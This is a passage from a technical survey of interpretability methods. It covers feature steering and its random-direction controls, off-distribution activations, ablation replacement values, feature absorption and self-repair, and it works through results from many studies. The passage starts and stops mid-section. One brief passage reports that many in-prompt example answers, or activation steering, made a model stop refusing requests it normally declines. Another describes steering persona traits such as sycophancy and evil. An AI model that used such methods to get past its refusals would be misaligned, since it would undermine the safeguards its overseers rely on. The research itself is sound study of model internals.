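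For comparison, they steered with one random direction of the same length as the probe's and at right angles to it. The table gives the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points, for 100 stories per condition. Steering strength is in multiples of the usual spread of activations along the probe's direction.

| Strength | Steering towards social events | Steering away | Random direction | Towards, relative to random | Away, relative to random |
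|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 | +23.7 | −17.8 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 | +33.9 | −24.9 |

Without the random-direction control, a reader would attribute the whole 24.4-point fall at strength 16 to the probe's direction. The random direction produced a fall of 6.6 points, about a quarter of that. But the effect of steering towards social events looks larger when the random direction is the baseline.

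This correction assumes that steering of any kind lowers the share of social events by about the same amount, which one random direction isn't enough to establish. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also only added the random direction and never subtracted it. If subtracting it had lowered the share too, general disturbance would be the likely cause, whereas a rise would make it more likely that the shift was peculiar to that direction.

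Steering along the probe's direction still had a clear effect, both towards and away from social events, but it also changed other aspects of the stories. At strength 16, steering towards social events reduced the share of events involving a change within a character by 7.0 points and the share involving a change in the outside world by 9.8 points. An event could have several labels, so a rise in social events didn't have to lower the other shares.

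### The steering grid

Most tests of a feature's label use one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, treat such a test as one cell in a larger grid. The rows are kinds of edit: one feature, several features together, or a random direction. The columns are coefficients, which set the strength of the edit. They explored the grid mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba, then repeated the main tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

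The researchers looked for features that were more active when Qwen answered open-ended personal questions, such as what fascinates it, than when it gave practical instructions. Qwen tends to answer the personal questions by talking about consciousness and reality. To check for side effects, the researchers also steered the model while it wrote a recipe for tomato soup, explained a car engine or described how to change a flat tyre.

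One feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on answers in which the model denied having thoughts or feelings. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, amplifying it should have kept them common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked eight questions about the model's nature, 12 times each, at five coefficients:

| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
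| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model often dropped the disclaimer and wrote contemplatively about the nature of thought. At +1,000, it repeated such phrases over and over. The label therefore described the output over only part of the range.

However, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of obvious repetition. The example from Gemma was cleaner, because the text stayed as varied as before. Steering against a similar feature with a coefficient of −200 cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share of answers written as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent change of style. They attribute this to Qwen's text breaking down at the steering strengths needed to change its style, and don't estimate how common such changes are.

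They then steered against three Qwen features at once, with labels relating to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. At a coefficient of −500, steering against all three damaged the answers to practical tasks, while steering against the philosophy feature alone did not. Some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with misspellings and invented codes. One began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed quantities such as "Vc. 100+".

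The joint edit also moves the activation further than a single-feature edit with the same coefficient. The three directions are nearly at right angles and their sum has a length of 1.91, so a coefficient of −500 moves the activation about 955 units. A fair comparison needs a coefficient of about −1,000 for single features and random directions. All three kinds of edit then made the activation about one and a half times as long and left it with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the original. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried five other sets of three features, which were active on practical tasks and had no special link to the personal questions.

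| Edit | Answers with placeholder text | Answers flagged as degenerate | Word diversity relative to the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features, −500 each | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three, −500 each | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

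The joint edit produced placeholder text in 9.7% of answers, compared with 0.25% for the random directions. The gap remains among recipes alone, where the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400. The true gap is probably even larger. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen read the flagged answers and found that all seven from the joint edit were real cases, but three of the six from random directions had been flagged for ordinary phrases such as "fiscal year (FY)". So neither the size of the edit nor the number of features can explain the placeholder text.

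But the other columns don't show that random directions are harmless, because the placeholder detector detects only invented codes of the kind that the joint edit produced and scores most other damage as zero. On the general test for degenerate text, random directions did about twice as much damage as the joint edit, and some of the other feature sets did far more. The three features cause an unusual kind of damage, but it is less clear that they cause an unusual amount.

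The general test misses much of the damage. It flags an answer only if it is very short, repeats one word at least six times in a row or contains a long run of one character. Random directions reduced word diversity (the number of different words divided by the total) by about a third, but the test flagged only 8.5% of the resulting answers. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the three features together, it flagged none of the practical answers, although their word diversity was 0.35 of normal. A researcher who relied on this test could easily mistake a damaged model for one that had changed its style.

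In the other two models, Gemma and Llama, feature directions again damaged practical tasks more than random directions of similar size. In Gemma, amplifying three features together made 21 of 36 practical answers degenerate, compared with 2 of 120 for random directions. In Llama, steering against three features made 20.8% of practical answers degenerate, compared with none for random directions. But an edit of matched size to a single feature made 12.5% degenerate and reduced diversity by a similar amount, so part of the apparent joint effect came from the size of the edit.

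These results show that random directions can be a misleading standard for specificity. On tasks like the soup recipe, which the chosen features were never meant to affect, those features beat the random directions by doing more harm.

### How to read a control's result

If the control also makes the behaviour collapse, either the edit is too strong or the network is fragile at that point. Repeating both edits at lower strengths can help distinguish these cases. If at some lower strength the chosen feature still has its effect and the control does nothing, the first edit was too strong. If random features still do serious damage at every strength that affects the target, the network is probably fragile there, and a drop in performance is poor evidence of what any feature does. About one in ten ablations seemed to do such damage in the action expert of the robot policy π0.5.

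If the random control does nothing, the choice of direction matters, but the chosen direction may still affect many behaviours or simply break the model. In a pilot by Jung and colleagues with Gemma-4-31B, steering away from social events at strength 8 lowered their share by 13.9 points, but steering towards them also lowered it, by 11.7 points. The annotating model judged most of the stories in both steering conditions to be degenerate, while none of the stories written with the random direction broke down. An experimenter who had only steered away from social events and compared the result with the random control might have concluded that the probe's direction controlled them.

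## How large edits take a model outside its normal activations

An edit can do damage even when its direction represents the intended feature. During training, a network's later layers receive only activations produced by the earlier layers, so training does little to determine how the later layers respond to very different activations. An edit can create such an activation, but it isn't obvious how different an activation has to be to count as off-distribution.

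### Measuring how unusual an activation is

We can compare the edited activation with the original by the change in its length, or *norm*, and by the cosine between the two. If steering adds a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and r times as long, the new length is √(1 + r²) times the old one, and the cosine is 1 ÷ √(1 + r²).

| Relative strength r | Length compared with the original | Cosine with the original |
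|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 0.55 |

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that activation lengths vary a lot between layers and between model families, so the same coefficient could be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. Its experiments therefore set r directly, from 0 to 1.

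The size of an edit can't show whether the edited activation is unusual. If an experimenter replaces a model's whole activation for Paris with its activation for Tokyo, the change may be large, but the result is a normal activation. A much smaller edit could produce a very unusual activation if it alters a number that hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

To detect when an edit takes a model outside its normal activations, a researcher has to compare the edited activations with a large sample of natural ones. One measure is the *earth mover's distance* (EMD), the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each edited activation with a different natural one. Suppose each activation is a single number and the natural ones are 1, 2 and 3. If an edit turns them into 2, 3 and 1, every activation has changed but the EMD is zero. If it turns them into 2, 3 and 4, the EMD is 1.

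Even two samples of natural activations have some earth mover's distance (EMD) between them, so the EMD between edited and natural activations has to be compared with that baseline. Because the EMD is an average, it can be small even when a few activations are extreme. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses measures such as the distance from each edited activation to the nearest natural one.

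### How a swap between normal activations can produce an abnormal one

Grant, Han and colleagues prove that copying one number from one natural activation into another can produce an activation outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. If we take the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre.

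More generally, taking the first number from (u₁, u₂) and the second from (v₁, v₂) gives a point outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > 1. If we pick both points at random from the whole disc, only about 9% of these swaps give a point outside it.

Swapping one number between two normal activations can produce an abnormal one, because the values one number can take may depend on the others. For example, an adult's height and a toddler's weight are each normal, but nobody has both. Grant, Han and colleagues show that every possible swap is safe only if each number can vary independently of the rest. If the normal activations form a shape without dents or gaps, this requires the shape to be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The swaps in the RAVEL benchmark can also produce abnormal activations.

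Grant, Han and colleagues then measured how far three common methods moved activations in language models from the Llama family:

- *Mean-difference patching* takes the difference between the average activations in two conditions and adds it to an activation.
- *SAE reconstruction* replaces an activation with the version that an SAE rebuilds.
- *Boundless DAS*, a form of distributed alignment search, learns a new set of coordinates for the activation and swaps the part that seems to encode one variable.

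With all three methods, the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations was larger than the natural baseline, even though such methods often change the target behaviour as intended. The sparse autoencoder result is the least relevant to editing features, because a careful feature edit keeps the reconstruction error. Grant, Han and colleagues stress that a difference doesn't make the conclusions drawn with these methods wrong.

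### Differences that later layers ignore

A difference from natural activations is harmless if nothing downstream responds to it. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the layer's output is exactly what it would have been without the edit. For example, a layer that uses only the first two of three numbers gives the same output whatever happens to the third.

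A change may also have no effect because later layers use only part of what a number encodes. For example, two numbers in an activation might rise together, so that the second is 1 when the first is low and 5 when it is high. Copying the 1 into an activation where the first number is high creates a combination that no input produces. But if later layers use only the sign of the second number, the output stays the same, because 1 and 5 are both positive.

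Whether the difference matters also depends on the experimenter's claim. In this example, it doesn't undermine the claim that the output depends on the sign of the second number. It could still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer, because that layer's activations might change even though the final answer does not.

### Pathways that ordinary inputs leave unused

The harmful cases involve what Grant, Han and colleagues call *hidden pathways*: parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs but that an edit activates, with an effect on behaviour. They demonstrate this with a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. An activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed into three units:

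unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three outputs and classifies the input as A if the total is above zero. Each class has two ordinary activations. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), so mean-difference patching adds this vector to the B activations to turn them into A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
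|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit succeeds 100% of the time in both cases, but the first success comes entirely from unit 3, which no ordinary input activates, while the second comes from unit 1, as it does for an ordinary A. An experimenter would have to look at the units to notice this difference. Otherwise, they might conclude from the success rate that the model normally tells A from B along this direction.

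Grant, Han and colleagues suggest checking an edit by moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and seeing whether the answer is still A. Here the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer goes back to B. They take this as confirmation that the edit worked only because it left the natural range. But that point is also the average of the two A activations, which the network itself classifies as B. The second edit used an ordinary unit, yet its activation moves to the same point and fails too, so failing this check is weak evidence against an edit.

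A simpler example shows how an edit can appear to confirm a false account of what one number does. Suppose a network's answer depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and that h₁ and h₂ are equal on every ordinary input. They always cancel out, so only h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. If an experimenter copies only h₂ from the second activation into the first, the result is (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives y = −1. The network now gives the second activation's answer, as it would if h₂ encoded the decision. Grant, Han and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks, but the example shows that even a successful swap can credit the wrong component.

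A hidden pathway can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. To show this, Grant, Han and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, to the three-unit network, along with a number k that represents the context. After the edit to the first B activation, the scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and k − 0.5 for C, with ties going to the earlier letter. The network therefore answers A when k is at most 0.75 and C when k is higher. Without the edit, it answers C only when k exceeds 1.25.

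An experimenter who tested the edit only in contexts with a low k would find no side effect. Nobody can test every context, so Grant, Han and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones.

### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

For methods that learn which part of an activation to swap, Grant, Han and colleagues propose a remedy. If a swap is meant to give a sentence a past tense and a negative sentiment, they average the natural activations for sentences that already have both. This average, g, becomes a target for the edited activation ĥ. Training minimises

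behavioural error + ε (½ |ĥ − g|² − ½ cos(ĥ, g))

where ε sets how much weight the target gets compared with changing the behaviour correctly. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small values of ε reduced the EMD without making the swaps less accurate.

They also tried the remedy on simulated activations with ten classes and two known meaningful dimensions. The EMD along those dimensions was 0.032 after training on behaviour alone and 0.007 after training on the target alone. More than 99% of swaps succeeded in both cases.

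Staying closer to natural activations also seemed to improve accuracy when the researchers applied the learned swaps to new classes. Differences in EMD accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy across 30 training runs. But these runs mixed three training methods, which may have differed in other ways that affected accuracy.

The remedy penalises harmless differences as well as harmful ones, and Grant, Han and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways. The remedy also needs natural examples of the intended combination. If an experimenter changes only a city's country, the result can be a city that is in Japan but also in Europe, and no natural examples of that exist.

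### Activations that no prompt can produce

Steering nearly always creates an activation that no prompt could have produced exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. For any given prompt, they treat the squared distance between its activation and the steered one as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, which means it is smooth and either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with probability zero. They show that it isn't zero everywhere, so an exact match has probability zero if the parameters start at random values, and they argue that this still holds after training. Intuitively, a model accepts only finitely many prompts, so their activations are single points in a continuous space, and a shift by a steering vector is unlikely to land exactly on one of them.

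The proof covers random steering vectors as well as vectors calculated from the difference between two sets of prompts. An experimenter could construct a vector that makes the activation at one token match another prompt's, but Mishra and colleagues show that, with probability 1, the match would end at the next token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover the rounding in real computers, although a test on a model with heavily rounded numbers gave similar results.

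Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from the activations of three small chat models. Their method searches the whole vocabulary at each position for a token that produces the given activation. It recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they instead chose the token with the nearest activation at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even after strong steering. The steered activations matched no prompt, but they were usually still closer to those of the original prompt than to the alternatives.

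Prompting and steering can produce the same behaviour with different activations. Mishra and colleagues gave one model up to 64 examples of answers to requests that it normally refuses. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did when steered, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples.

A steered activation that no prompt can produce does not necessarily damage the model's output. The theorem applies equally to an edit that reduces the model's text to nonsense and to one that changes the activation by a millionth of its length, which would hardly change the output of a smooth network. Side effects depend on how close the steered activation is to natural ones and how the later layers respond to the remaining difference. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

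### Choosing a replacement value for ablation

Removing a component by setting it to zero can also give it a value outside its normal range. If a neuron's output is always between 4 and 6, no input produces a zero. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that such an unusual value can act as a strong signal to the components that receive it.

Unlike neurons, most SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so zero is an ordinary value for them. Setting one to zero can still produce an abnormal combination of feature values. If two features are always active together, ablating one leaves the other active alone, which never happens on ordinary inputs. Zero is also unusual for a feature that is active at nearly every token.

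Researchers have tried several other replacement values. Suppose a component outputs 4 on 60% of inputs and 9 on the other 40%:

| Ablation method | Replacement value | Does the component ever output this? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Mean | 6 | No |
| Peak, the most common value | 4 | Yes |
| Resampling from another input | 4 or 9 | Yes |

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes replacing a neuron's activation with its peak (most common) value, because its outputs often cluster around one number. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead proposes using the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

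*The Hydra Effect* (2023) justifies resampling on the grounds that every replacement value occurred naturally. But resampling also swaps values between two inputs, so, as in the disc example, the combination may be abnormal even if each value is normal. Replacing an activation with the mean has a similar weakness, since the average of several natural activations can be quite unlike any of them, as in the three-unit network, where the average A activation did not count as an A.

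The choice of replacement value also affects what the ablation removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with a mean or resampled value deletes only the information that varies across the inputs the value came from. If all those inputs are questions in English, the replacement still contains the information that the text is an English question. Replacing the activation with zero removes that information too, so the model may fail a task for reasons unrelated to what makes the task distinctive.

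Replacing activations with zeros sometimes does the most damage, but not always. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, so more of the network had to be kept to maintain good performance. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image classifiers, replacing activations with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with their means.

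Replacing components with zeros can also make an explanation look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) replaced everything outside a small group of components to test whether the group was enough to produce a language model's prediction. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 3% with resampled values. Because most of what the model adds to the residual stream at a given position works against the predicted token, setting the other components to zero helps the prediction even if the chosen group does little to explain it.

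No single replacement value is neutral in every network, so a result is more convincing if it holds with several values. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments, replacing activations with their means instead of zeros.

### What happens as steering gets stronger

Stronger steering usually makes the target behaviour more likely at first, but it also makes the output worse. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain both with a quantity called *validity*, which stands for how well the later layers can process the steered activation. It falls from 1 towards 0 as the activation moves away from natural ones. For positive steering strengths m, they write it as

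D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² ÷ L)^(−p)

where m₊ is the strength at which steering brings the activation back to the natural range, and L and p determine how quickly validity falls on either side of it. Negative strengths have their own three constants.

To measure the effect of steering, Xu and colleagues prepare two answers to each question, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite. *Preference* is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. They model it as

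preference = (αm + β) D(m) + b

where α, β and b are constants. The term αm is the push towards the concept, and D(m) weakens it as the activation becomes less valid. For example, set α, L and p to 1, 100 and 1, and the other constants to zero:

| Strength m | Validity D(m) | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 |

Steering at strengths 5 and 20 would change the preference equally, but at 20 the later layers would handle the activation far less reliably. An experimenter who measured only the preference would miss this difference.

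The second measure, *utility*, is based on the combined probability of the two prepared answers. It is meant to show whether the model can still do the task, regardless of which answer is more probable. In the formula, steering strength affects utility only through D(m).

Xu and colleagues tested the formulas on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference rose almost linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and fell in both directions. The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in these curves in most settings.

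The close fit doesn't establish that leaving the natural range causes the decline. Xu and colleagues assume that the distance from this range grows with steering strength, but don't measure it. A formula with eight or nine adjustable constants can also fit many smooth curves. Most importantly, they assume that the steering direction has no direct effect on utility, and they therefore attribute any loss to falling validity. If the direction also encoded something the task needed, utility could fall in much the same way. Measured utility would also fall if the model gave a good answer worded differently from the prepared ones.

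In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B along directions for six persona traits, including humour, sycophancy and evil. Another language model scored the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. For all six traits in both models, coherence fell at lower steering strengths and more steeply when steering amplified the trait than when it suppressed it.

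Adding a vector moves the activation as far as subtracting it, so distance from the original can't explain this difference. Izawa and colleagues suggest that suppressing a trait moves the model towards behaviour that is common for it, while amplifying the trait moves it towards behaviour it rarely shows. This would fit the idea that amplifying takes activations outside their normal range sooner, but scores for the text can't confirm where the activations are. For hallucination, one of the traits, part of the fall in coherence also comes from how it is measured, because the coherence score penalises made-up information.

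Standard benchmarks detected little of the damage. MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of normal for every trait except hallucination, even when the edits were strong enough to make the models' open-ended answers incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test fell modestly, but only after coherence had collapsed.

How much coherence a model loses also depends on where the edit is made, and much of the damage from the usual residual-stream edit is avoidable. Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in each model that strongly influenced persona and steered only those. In 20 of 24 comparisons, this gave better control of the trait at acceptable levels of coherence than steering elsewhere, including in the residual stream. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the usual edit.

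### Steering along a curve

Some concepts have a natural order, and the activations for them may lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line then leaves the curve and passes through a region that the model doesn't normally use. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers formed a loop, with the days in order.

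They fitted a smooth curve through these averages and compared two paths from one day to another, one along the curve and one straight between the same endpoints. At 50 points along each path, they replaced the model's activation and recorded the probability of each answer. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but probability jumped between days that aren't next to each other along the straight line.

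To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the answer probabilities that the model gives without edits. They then calculated how far the probabilities strayed from it along each path, where lower scores are better:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
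| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line did worse on every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also started from the outputs and searched for activations that would make them change naturally. The paths they found were closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was, though the match was far from perfect, especially for ages.

Following the natural activations can also help to isolate one behavioural factor. In another task, the model learned a five-by-five grid of words from its prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved surface to the activations and moved along one of its two dimensions. Depending on the dimension, the model's predictions moved along a single row or a single column. With straight-line steering, they jumped between the start and end positions. Control along the surface was unusually selective, but it required knowing the arrangement in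 advance and collecting activations for every position. *Manifold Steering* also replaces activations with points on the fitted surface, so it doesn't show that a single SAE feature can be edited as cleanly.

An edit's distance from the original activation can be a poor guide to the damage it does. Suppose the activations for the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and we want to move from Monday to Thursday. Halfway along the straight line between them, the activation is 0.97 from Monday and only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, where there are no natural activations. Halfway along the arc, it is further from Monday, at 1.25, but still in the natural range, on the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday.

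However, the two paths also differ in direction, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of direction. The other studies of edit strength don't separate them either. Xu and colleagues vary the strength along one direction at a time, which changes the distance and the amount of the concept together. Izawa and colleagues compare opposite directions at equal distances from the original, but the edited activations may not be equally far from the nearest natural ones. Comparisons between feature directions and random directions of equal length have the same problem.

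To separate the effect of distance from the effect of direction, a researcher could edit along several directions, adjusting the strength of each edit until the edited activations were equally far from natural ones. If some directions still did much more damage than others, distance couldn't be the whole explanation. Repeating the test at several distances would show how much the damage depends on distance along each direction.

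## Editing one feature compared with editing several

An edit to one feature can also change too little. If several features carry the same information, a model may behave normally after an experimenter ablates one of them, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the behaviour doesn't depend on that feature. Editing more features at once makes this mistake less likely, but it usually causes more side effects.

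### Feature splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when an SAE divides one concept among several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a simple example from a search for the features that Gemma-2-2B uses to name a word's first letter. One SAE had two features for the letter L, one active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". Ablating the lowercase feature should therefore have no effect on "London".

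Splitting does little harm if the experimenter finds both features. *Absorption* is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover, and the general feature stays inactive on them. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But it was about five times as strong on this word, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

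Chanin and colleagues then ablated the features and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its scores for the other letters. On the word "short", ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S component from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. So the model was getting the first letter from a feature that an experimenter would have labelled "short".

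SAE training encourages absorption because it rewards having few active features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions s and t, of length 1 and at right angles. Whenever "short" is present, "starts with S" is too, so the activation is s + t. Two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with the direction (s + t) ÷ √2 rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the SAE uses one fewer active feature without losing accuracy.

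Chanin and colleagues tested an SAE on four artificial concepts at right angles to one another. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE found all four. When a specific concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one. Absorption therefore doesn't require the overlapping directions of superposition.

Editing one feature can change too little or too much, depending on which feature the experimenter picks. For example, ablating the "starts with S" feature leaves the model able to spell "short", while ablating the "short" feature to remove the word's meaning also removes the information that it starts with S.

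A larger dictionary doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested on a language model, and it was more common in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once. They probably missed some cases, because they counted only those in which the general features were completely inactive and one absorbing feature mattered far more than any other.

### Self-repair

After an ablation, a model's later layers can also change what they contribute and restore part of the lost effect, which is called *self-repair*. Researchers studying GPT-2 Small had already noticed "backup heads", attention heads that became more important when others were missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

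The model completed factual sentences, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. The experimenters ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its outputs from other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original top-ranked token. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more. Some late layers that normally lower the top token's score also lowered it less after the ablation. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

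The Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which was one early guess at the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution instead of a narrow task. They found self-repair too, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and on some prompts the later layers overcorrected.

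Part of the repair occurs because a transformer rescales its final activation to a standard size before producing its scores. Suppose this activation extends 4 units towards the correct answer and 3 units at right angles to it, so its length is 5. After rescaling to length 1, the part towards the answer is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If an ablation removes 1 of the 4 units, the length falls to √18, or about 4.24, and the rescaled part is 3 ÷ 4.24 = 0.71. Without the change in scale, it would have been 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Rescaling therefore reduces the loss from 0.2 to about 0.09, although no other component has compensated for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to small groups of neurons.

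Both studies ablated attention heads or whole attention layers, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether removing a single feature has the same result. An experimenter can check by comparing the later layers' contributions with and without the edit. If the behaviour survives and those contributions haven't changed, other features were probably already carrying the information. If the contributions have grown, the network is compensating, and the small change in behaviour understates what the feature does in the unedited model.

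### When ablating one feature changes almost nothing

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how a small chat model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, represents who is speaking. They compared its features when it answered as an ordinary assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew the feature was tied to. They mention this only briefly and give no figures, so we can't tell how rare a change was.

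Ablating one feature may leave a behaviour intact for two reasons. An SAE may split a representation among several features, so the others remain after the ablation. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens, with different features at each, and reproduce the behaviour from another position.

Danilov and colleagues used steering because adding a direction can produce a behaviour even when many other features also carry it. They steered each feature both ways because the two directions can have effects that don't look like opposites. For example, amplifying certain features made the writing more poetic, while steering against them made the model stop writing and comment on its task as an assistant.

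Steering and ablation test different things. If amplifying a feature produces a behaviour, its direction can produce that behaviour, but the model may not normally use it that way. For example, one feature was active only when the model began a story. Steering with it made the model describe how someone should write the story, which it doesn't usually do when the feature is active.

Steering against a feature can push it well below zero, whereas ablation only sets it to zero. Danilov and colleagues subtracted twice the feature's highest observed strength at every token. For a feature at half its highest strength, that is four times what ablation would subtract. They acknowledge that such edits take the model off-distribution.

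As a control, they steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, at strengths drawn from the real features. At the earliest layer, 36 of the 50 changed the text consistently enough to pass the test they used to select features, and at the latest layer 20 did. None of the random directions brought out the assistant, so that effect does depend on the direction. A consistent change in the text is much weaker evidence that the direction matters.

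Two features had a particularly strong influence on whether the model spoke as a character or as an assistant describing one. Both were active in fewer than 8% of ordinary assistant samples and in every sample where the user asked for a story. When Danilov and colleagues steered against either one, the characters became simpler and the assistant's way of speaking returned. Steering against both had the strongest effect. They don't claim these are the only features involved. Part of the extra effect could come from the larger size of the joint edit, as it did when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together.

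### A different dictionary from each training run

An SAE's parameters start at random values set by a *random seed*, so training with a different seed gives a different dictionary for the same network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether an ablation in one dictionary has an equivalent in another.

The experiments used two networks that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings there were five SAEs, identical except for their seeds. The test paired each sampled feature with one in another SAE, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. It then ablated the two features separately on the same images and compared the changes in the network's output:

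error = Σ |δ′ − δ|² ÷ Σ |δ|²

Here δ is the change from ablating the original feature, δ′ is the change from ablating its partner, and the sums run over the images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A partner whose ablation changed the output in the same direction but half as much would barely pass.

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Passed with a weighted mix of the second SAE's features | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
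|---|---|---|---|
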